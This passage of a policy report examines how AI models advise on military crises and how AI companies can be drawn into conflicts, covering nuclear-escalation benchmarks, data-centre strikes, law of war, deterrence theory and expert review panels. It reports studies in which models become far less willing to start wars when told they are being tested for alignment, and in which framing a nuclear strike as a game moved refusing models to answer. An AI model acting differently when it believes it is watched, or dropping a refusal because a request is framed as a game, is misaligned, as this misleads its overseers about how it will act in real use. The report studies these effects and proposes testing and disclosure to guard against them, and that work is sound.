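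The models' answers also varied with the country asking. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models did cite policies such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier CSIS benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), tested seven older models on about 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Those models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two benchmarks used different questions, so neither shows a general bias for or against any country.

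Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

Language sometimes had a much larger effect. When neither side in Touchent's board game was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another test, with the prompt in English, the model recommended a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. An American officer and a Japanese officer could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get opposite advice. However, five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

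### Do models treat it as a game?

A natural objection to all these experiments is that a model may recognise an exercise and play along. Its choices would then be no better evidence of how it would act in a real crisis than ruthless chess moves are of the player's character.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how models' willingness to start a war changes when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low chances of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding it lowered average willingness from 21 to 7, and willingness fell for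 every model.

The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success ranked first for 17 of the 20 models, but adding it put civilian deaths first for 12. This happened mainly because success and public support counted for less, while the weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it will be in use.

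Touchent used the board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They all answered once the strike was a move in a game. Calling an exercise a game may therefore make models look more dangerous than they would be in real use, while an obvious safety test makes them look safer. But armed forces run wargames constantly, and a model often can't tell from a prompt whether an officer is running an exercise or handling a crisis. If calling something a game is enough to stop a model from refusing, an officer could do that in a real crisis too, perhaps without meaning to.

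### Would officers follow the advice?

Bad advice does less harm if people ignore it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether they do, using 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

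In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow it, according to Defense One (2026). Their training may explain the difference, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many people had learned from using chatbots that AI makes mistakes.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) found similar wariness among 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. They were less wary when the system's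 recommendations came with explanations. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the personnel would have been as careful if nobody had been studying them, a doubt that also applies to Chupilkin's models.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice no more often under time pressure, but when they did, their average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without time pressure. Time pressure may therefore make the mistakes people make by following a machine larger, but not more frequent.

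Experiments like these leave out career pressures. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who overrules a model and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can say he used the best tool available. This seems plausible, and the pressure could lead officers to follow advice they doubt.

None of this research tests a president who has two days and a room full of advisers. Such a leader would probably question a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. An option the model left out is harder to notice. If a staff officer asks the model for five options and none is a concession or an explanation of an accident, the president may see nothing obviously wrong with the list.

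### What to test and disclose before a crisis

A developer that had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have considered it cautious. Tests for crisis advice should therefore vary the conditions that have changed models' answers in these studies. Developers should run the same crisis with and without a deadline, from a winning and a losing position, and in every language the customer uses. They should repeat each question many times and not tell the model that the exercise is a safety test. They should also let the model write its own options as well as choose from a menu, and check whether it ever suggests making a concession or telling the other side about an accident.

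A model that answers consistently can still be unsafe. In the CSIS benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often. The developer and the armed forces should also test the complete system, with the instructions and documents that officers will use. They should give some officers deliberately bad advice under time pressure to see whether they catch it.

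Directive 3000.09 doesn't require any of these tests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. A developer would have to offer the tests, or the customer would have to put them in the contract.

Developers should give the customer the full range of a model's answers, along with the model version and the prompts, because an average would hide an occasional recommendation to use nuclear weapons. They should also tell the customer which changes in wording reverse the advice. A general assurance that the model has been extensively tested could do more harm than good. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, although the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right.

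Publishing every detail of a model's tests could show an enemy its weaknesses. Jensen and colleagues also worry that armed forces could use their results to pick the model that recommends force most often. A developer could publish its methods and overall results, but share the exact conditions under which the model recommends escalation only with the customer and its cleared overseers.

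## How can an AI company be drawn into a conflict?

An AI company can become a target in a conflict, or its decisions can change the conflict's course. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

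### Attacks and threats in the Iran war

Amazon divides each region into zones so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The March strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline, and banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which shut down that whole region. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, though most customers had already moved.

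Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July and claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, in response to the first Iranian strikes, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026).

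Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to hit. On 31 March they named 18 companies as "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The 18 companies included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle, which the Pentagon named a month later as suppliers for its classified networks, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November a senior Iranian official again threatened US-linked data centres if American strikes resumed.

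Iran said it attacked Amazon because the company supports American military intelligence. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence functions. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that American forces used the buildings Iran hit. The Pentagon requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception.

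Iran also had motives that didn't depend on the data centres' military use. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran attacked refineries and tourist attractions too, so it might have hit Amazon's data centres even if Amazon had no Pentagon contracts. The contracts gave Iran a justification, but there is little evidence that they were the real reason.

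### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war protects a building unless it is a military objective. A building is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. These tests come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the tests bind them as customary law.

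The tests apply to the building, not to the company that owns it. A data centre running a model that ranks targets for the current campaign meets both. A data centre that serves only banks fails, even if its owner has a Pentagon contract for other sites. A site where a developer trained a military model last year also fails if no armed force uses it now or plans to. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian media said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks.

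Commercial data centres usually serve many customers and separate their data with software instead of walls. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, the entire building can become a target if an army's work there passes both tests for a military target. An attack still must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Red Cross would count damage to other customers' servers in the building as civilian harm, while the United States and Israel would not. American cloud companies would therefore have less protection under their own government's view than under the Red Cross's.

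SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. That would probably require a new rule, because calling a site "critical" gives it no extra protection under the present one, as Just Security explains in another article. A company can do more to protect its data centres by keeping military work out of buildings that also handle civilian work. Amazon already makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon. Hickey and colleagues also recommend telling potential adversaries which sites are civilian, though they concede that many companies can't yet separate military from civilian work. A developer that rents its computing could at least ask its cloud provider where military requests will run.

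### When an engineer is a lawful target

A developer's employees are civilians. An enemy may not attack them unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they are doing so. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published the most widely used test in 2009. Under it, a civilian takes a direct part only if the act meets all of these conditions:

- it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things;
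- it causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a particular military operation that does;
- it is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

The second condition decides most cases at technology companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies it to Palantir. An engineer who helps run Maven for the bombing of Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even if they don't know which building the air force will hit next. An engineer who improves Palantir's general AI infrastructure is not, because that work only adds to a country's capacity to fight. By this reasoning, almost everyone at an AI developer keeps their protection, including the researchers who train its models. Engineers stationed in a military command, which OpenAI's contract allows, might be exceptions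 if they adjust a model while it is helping to select targets.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, would instead ask how critical a person's work is to the violence. He has argued on this basis that Iranian nuclear scientists could be lawful targets. The same test might also make lawful targets of a few leading AI researchers whose models an army depends on. Most experts reject the test, partly because a government could use it to justify killing almost any specialist.

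### Switching a service on or off

SpaceX, which now also owns the AI developer xAI, is the best-documented case of a technology company making a decision that could foreseeably escalate a conflict. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems there. A Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. The Ukrainian army soon depended on Starlink to direct artillery and drones, so its coverage affected where the army could fight.

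That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and Musk refused an emergency request to activate it. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". *Elon Musk* (Isaacson, 2023) reported that Musk had ordered existing coverage turned off, which Isaacson corrected after publication. Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones the following month, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Musk may have overestimated the risk, but this outcome does not prove that he did.

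Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also cut coverage near Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, withdrawing the service affected the fighting more directly than refusing to extend it.

Once an army depends on a service, the company that provides it can't stay neutral, because either supplying or withholding it helps one side. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could face the same choice, but one whose model runs on a classified network usually can't shut it off. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which reportedly gave the US government more control over where the service worked. That was an improvement, because a government can assess a nuclear threat using intelligence and diplomats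 that Elon Musk did not have.

### Blaming a state for a cyberattack

A company that investigates a hack compares the attackers' tools, servers and working hours with those in earlier cases. If it then publicly blames a government, other governments have to decide whether to respond, and the accused government may retaliate. *APT1*, a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant, traced attacks on 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The report made it harder for the US government to ignore the unit. The United States charged five of the unit's officers the next year, and China responded to the charges by pulling out of a joint working group on cybersecurity.

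AI developers now also accuse foreign states of backing cyberattacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A developer can see the attackers' prompts and outside investigators cannot, so its conclusion may be well founded but hard for others to check. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail.

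A company can accuse the wrong country of a cyberattack because attackers plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of the code pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged this evidence, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. North and South Korean athletes had marched together at the opening ceremony, so a confident early accusation against the North could have damaged a rare diplomatic opening. No company's accusation is known to have started a war.

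### Releasing a model that can hack

A model with strong hacking ability can find flaws in software faster than the software's owners repair them. If a state or a criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital or a power station, the victim's government has to decide whom to blame and how to respond. In April 2017, for example, hackers published a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later North Korea used it in WannaCry, an attack on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry did not lead to armed conflict. A capable model could be more dangerous than the stolen tool, because it can find flaws for which no repair exists yet.

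A developer can reduce this danger by giving defenders the model first, but a limited release can alarm a rival state. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the public had no access to it. Chinese officials could not tell whether the agency was repairing American networks or looking for ways into Chinese ones, and would have been prudent to assume both.

### Fear of a rival's lead

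States may also attack AI projects because of what those projects could produce. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that this threat could keep the peace. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state that gets superintelligence first might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.
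2. Its rivals would find either outcome intolerable.
3. They can sabotage the project, first by espionage and cyberattack and, if those fail, by bombing data centres.
4. Each state can foresee this, so none will race for sole control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states agree on which projects would provoke sabotage and build large data centres away from cities.

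Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI project has probability *p* of giving the rival a decisive lead, and that it would lose *L* if that happened. Sabotage would succeed with probability *q* and bring losses of *C*, including from retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented values of 100 for *L*, 0.5 for *q* and 15 for *C*, it is worthwhile if *p* is above 30%. A chief executive who announces that superintelligence will arrive next year could raise a rival government's estimate of *p* from 20% to 40%, even if the company has built nothing new. If the developer spreads its work over many sites and *q* falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 75%.

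Critics doubt that governments could estimate *p* well enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Generous and colleagues show that forecasts can fail badly even without secrecy. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did would have taken until the 2070s. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about someone else's software.

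Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states can watch large data centres and recruit insiders, and that the alternatives are worse. The largest projects are indeed hard to hide. But seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its models can do, and a wrong guess could start the war the threat is supposed to prevent.

No government has admitted sabotaging an AI project to stop superintelligence. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the same site. The 2026 strikes on data centres in Bahrain and the UAE show that governments are willing to bomb such targets during a war, but there is no sign that the damage slowed the development of any leading model.

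### Two suppliers and their limits

Competition for military contracts can also weaken developers' limits on use. Suppose two similar developers, A and B, compete for work worth 10, and each can keep its limits or drop them. If they offer the same terms, they share the work equally. If only one drops its limits, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Dropping them also has a cost, in lost staff and customers and in the risk of a scandal. That cost is 3 if both do it, but 5 for a company that does it alone, because people who object can move to its rival. (All of these figures are invented.)

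| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A drops its limits** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies do best if both keep their limits. But if A is sure that B will drop its limits, A should drop its own too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. If A thinks B will drop its limits with probability *p*, A can expect 5 − 4*p* if it keeps its own limits and 4 − 2*p* if it drops them, so dropping them is better when *p* is above one half. Each company may therefore give up its limits only because it expects the other to, and both end up with 2 instead of 5.

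The government can change this result. If it also punishes a company that holds out, so that the company loses other business worth 3, A should drop its limits once *p* exceeds 20%. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably had this effect on other developers. If the government instead lets a company that holds out keep work worth 3 on tasks its limits don't affect, A does better by keeping its limits, whatever *p* is.

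A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would end the problem, since neither company could gain by dropping them. Publishing contract terms would also help, because A would no longer have to guess what B had accepted. The companies can't easily solve the problem on their own, because an agreement between competitors on what to offer a customer may break antitrust law. If a company lost only 3 by dropping its limits alone, it would get 6 by doing so, and should drop them whatever it expected its rival to do.

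Events in 2026 roughly fit the model. xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February, OpenAI accepted a similar term hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing, and Google followed in April. But each company may have had its own reasons, including a sincere belief that elected governments should decide which uses to allow. It is also uncertain whether looser terms make escalation more likely. They could if an AI model starts doing work it is too unreliable for, but nobody has publicly traced an escalation to a developer dropping a limit.

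### Talk of a race with China

AI companies sometimes present what is good for them as what their country needs to compete with China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said America would otherwise lose the race. Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", because it assumes that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead.

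The competition with China is real, so the question is whether the measure a company wants would help. Money to protect model weights from Chinese spies clearly would help, but exempting a company's consumer chatbot from a state's safety law would help much less.

Such talk could contribute to a conflict if a rival government believes it and speeds up its own military projects, or decides it must act before it falls too far behind. Something similar happened with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and Air Force officials warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. The United States had meanwhile expanded its own missile force, and many historians think this imbalance was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba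 in 1962. There is much weaker evidence that talk by AI companies has had a comparable effect. China had its own reasons to invest in military AI, and outsiders can't tell how much American companies' statements added to them.

### Suppliers that prevent wars

Those who favour supplying armed forces reply that this overlooks the wars that deterrence prevents. An aggressor that expects to lose has less reason to attack, so a developer that strengthens a democracy's forces may prevent escalation. If every developer stayed away from military work to avoid becoming a target, an aggressor might expect an easier victory.

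This is a serious argument, but it is hard to test because nobody can count the wars that deterrence prevented. Starlink helped Ukraine survive, but only after deterrence had failed. American superiority in AI did not stop Iran from attacking Amazon's data centres, though deterrence could hardly be expected to work on a country the United States was already bombing.

Whether a stronger supplier makes war less likely also depends on what it supplies. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states can protect themselves without alarming others when defence has the advantage and looks different from offence. Generous and colleagues encounter the difficulty of doing this when they consider how the United States could still deter an enemy whose AI had found a way to defeat existing American weapons. Replacing those weapons takes too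 long (the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031), so they suggest preparing many different ways to strike back, but admit that this could start "a destabilizing arms race".

A model that repairs flaws in the power grid or helps shoot down drones makes an attack less likely to succeed and gives a rival little to fear. A model that could find every Chinese missile submarine might also deter China for a time, but in a crisis it would give Chinese leaders a reason to fire their missiles before losing them.

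## How should a company involve policy experts in escalatory decisions?

A developer needs policy experts for escalatory decisions, meaning choices that could foreseeably make a conflict wider or more intense, though it can make most of its decisions without them. Its engineers can measure how well a model finds submarines, but few of them have studied how a government might react to the danger of losing its submarines. Policy experts, who have worked in defence, diplomacy, intelligence or the law of war, are more likely to know.

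| Decision | What a policy expert could add | Time the company may have |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing a new military use, such as ranking targets | How officers would really use the model, and who would answer for mistakes | Weeks |
| Tuning a model for offensive cyber work | Which attacks a nuclear-armed rival might mistake for something worse | Weeks |
| Releasing a model with a dangerous ability | Whom to warn first, and how rivals would interpret a limited release | Weeks or months |
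| Naming the state behind a cyberattack | What the accused government might do, and which negotiations it could upset | Days |
| Suspending a service in a crisis | Who depends on it at that moment, and what their enemy would do next | Hours |

Companies sometimes make these decisions too quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's February agreement with the Pentagon "definitely rushed", The Intercept reports, and within three days OpenAI had added stronger wording on surveillance. A lawyer who knew how intelligence agencies use the word "surveillance" could probably have found the weakness in the original wording before anyone signed.

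### What the companies have now

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of 11 former senators, officials and congressional advisers (Anthropic, 2025). Two of them, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had run the agency responsible for America's nuclear warheads. Another, Christopher Fonzone, had led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers had secretly approved the StellarWind wiretaps two decades earlier. These people know a lot about escalation and about how governments justify their actions to themselves. But the company asked them to identify uses for its models, deepen its partnerships with government and support industry standards. It did not mention any power to review or stop anything.

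Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure the company's position in a lucrative market. That interpretation fits the tasks Anthropic listed, although members may give blunter advice in private. Reuters noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council.

One council member, Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington think tank, also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic, the trust selects members of the company's board and advises both the board and management, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Choosing directors is a real power, but it works too slowly to help a trustee stop a dangerous contract within days of hearing about it.

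OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest known powers of any such body. The company created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined in June. Altman left that September, and the committee gained the authority to delay a model's launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024). A year later its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. He has since testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee has delayed some releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

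The OpenAI Foundation says the committee oversees safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". That could include a Pentagon contract, but the committee's publicly known powers concern model releases. Nakasone appears to be the only member with a military career.

In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he will advise the company's partners on modernising their national security policy. The job the company described doesn't include reviewing OpenAI's own decisions, though Driscoll would be useful on a panel that did, because he helped to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine.

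OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the Pentagon, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Anthropic engineers at the NSA. They are technical staff, and neither company has said they can halt a use they object to. In March OpenAI said the Pentagon also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue", which suggests the group would have no power over decisions.

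Developers' policy experts already advise the Pentagon. The 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained commit experts from all four companies to take part in tabletop exercises, and Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. The government wants more outside help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the government's personnel office to "initiate efforts" by 3 October to establish a reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" that agencies could call on. "AI talent" may not include diplomats or lawyers, and the reserve would serve the government, not the companies. Small Wars Journal calls the idea untested and expects problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay.

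Reservists might serve as special government employees, who may work at most 130 days in any 365-day period, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. Federal conflict-of-interest law would then normally keep a developer's employee out of decisions that affect the developer's finances, such as whose model an agency buys, but the employee could still help the agency understand an attack on the power grid.

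### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. They included William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state who later ran the CIA, and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year and could not block anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. A different member resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met.

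The council had not yet considered any of Google's decisions, so the dispute was over its membership. A company could lower the risk of such a dispute by publishing the panel's tasks first and then choosing people with the knowledge to do them. It would still need members whom some of its staff dislike, because a panel that all staff find agreeable will probably miss things.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. The company set it up in 2018 and the next year followed its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In spring 2022, after about a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, Axon's chief executive,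 Rick Smith, announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

Axon took its board's advice when there was no hurry and ignored it after a massacre, when the chief executive felt he had to do something. A war would put an AI company's executives in a similar state of mind. The resignations achieved what the vote had not, but board members can resign only once, and it worked because they could tell the public why they were leaving. An expert who resigned over a classified request could go to prison for explaining why.

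### What should start a review?

Armed forces have a more reliable way to ensure that a review happens. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Lawyers examine a weapon because it is new, whether or not anyone has complained, and are supposed to do so before the armed forces buy it. A major modification calls for another review.

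An AI company could keep a written list of decisions that always require review by policy experts, such as first using its model for targeting, loosening the model's refusals for a military customer, or accusing a foreign government. Without a list, a manager has to judge whether each case is sensitive enough for review, and a manager trying to close a contract will tend to decide that it isn't. The list has to be short, because experts who must also approve routine uses, such as chatbots that fill in travel forms, will soon stop reading carefully.

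Weapons reviews are a poor model in other ways. The lawyers usually work for the government that wants the weapon, and most governments keep the findings secret. The reviews cover only whether the weapon is lawful. A lawful weapon can still start a war, so a company's panel would also have to consider how a rival would respond.

### Who should sit, and what may they see?

To review a request involving a cyberattack, a company would want someone who has planned such operations, someone who has studied the target country for years, a lawyer who knows the law of war, and an engineer who knows how the model fails. Most people who have planned cyberattacks are former officials. They know which office has to approve an operation and what an agency tends to leave out of a request.

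Former officials may also be too close to their old colleagues or too interested in future contracts. OpenAI recruited Nakasone before it won a contract with Cyber Command, which he used to lead. Poulson asked the company whether it had done anything about the possible conflict of interest, but it did not reply. There is no evidence that Nakasone influenced the contract, but a panel will find it hard to convince people that it is independent if its members might have done so. When Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, joined Anthropic's council, he was also a director of Leidos, a large defence contractor.

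An expert may also have a history of conflict with an agency's leaders. Rogelberg writes that Driscoll had reportedly clashed with Hegseth, so Hegseth's staff might dismiss a sound warning from Driscoll as a grudge. A company can publish its experts' other roles, as Anthropic did. It can also pay them a fixed fee instead of shares and keep them out of reviews that involve an agency they recently led, though this may exclude the person who knows the agency best.

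Experts also depend on the government for the security clearances they need to examine secret operations. In April 2025 Donald Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A cleared expert may tone down an objection for fear of losing the clearance, so a company should include some people without clearances in decisions that involve few secrets, such as releasing a model or accusing a state. It may not be able to include them in reviews of classified operations.

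### Advice, delay or veto

Axon's experience is the best argument for giving experts a veto, because it shows that a chief executive can ignore advice just when it matters. The argument against a veto is that nobody elected the experts, and they face no consequences if their caution leaves an ally undefended. The Pentagon already resents what it sees as a supplier's veto over operations, and it would probably be no happier if the supplier's consultants held that veto.

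The experts' authority should depend on how much harm a delay would do. Delaying a model's release by a week seldom does much harm, whereas a company can never take back model weights it has published. A panel of experts should therefore be able to delay releases, as OpenAI's committee can, and also new military contracts. In a crisis, both helping and refusing can get people killed, so the chief executive should decide and answer for the result. The experts would advise, and a chief executive who overruled them would have to send the board written reasons.

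Cutting off a service that soldiers already rely on should require stronger justification than declining to provide a new one. A company could require its panel's consent before any suspension during fighting, so that no single executive could order a shutoff like the one Elon Musk reportedly ordered near Kherson. Despite NSPM-11, some customers, including foreign ones, will still depend on services that a company can switch off.

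Experts should write down their views before they hear one another's, whatever power they have. In 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in a memo to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Irving Janis (1972), in *Victims of Groupthink*, used the invasion as a leading example of a close-knit group that valued agreement more than checking its plan. Roderick Kramer (1998) reexamined the case with newer records and thought Kennedy's political calculations explained more than groupthink did. Written dissent helps whichever explanation is right, because it also records what a leader knew and chose to disregard.

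The experts should also state probabilities as numbers. Kennedy's military advisers gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. One of the officers who wrote the assessment later said this meant odds of about three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have found the phrase encouraging.

Each kind of decision also needs a deadline, and the company has to settle in advance what happens if the experts miss it. A sensible rule is to continue existing services but provide nothing new. This amounts to refusing the request, so it isn't neutral, but it leaves the customer no worse off than before it asked.

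A panel should record its own view before it consults the government. Officials may know that an accusation against China would wreck a negotiation the company has never heard of. But asking for information can turn into asking for permission, and few companies would find it easy to refuse a request like the one reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The panel should also agree on government contacts before a crisis. The tabletop exercises in the 2025 contracts would be a good opportunity to rehearse.

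### How good are experts' forecasts?

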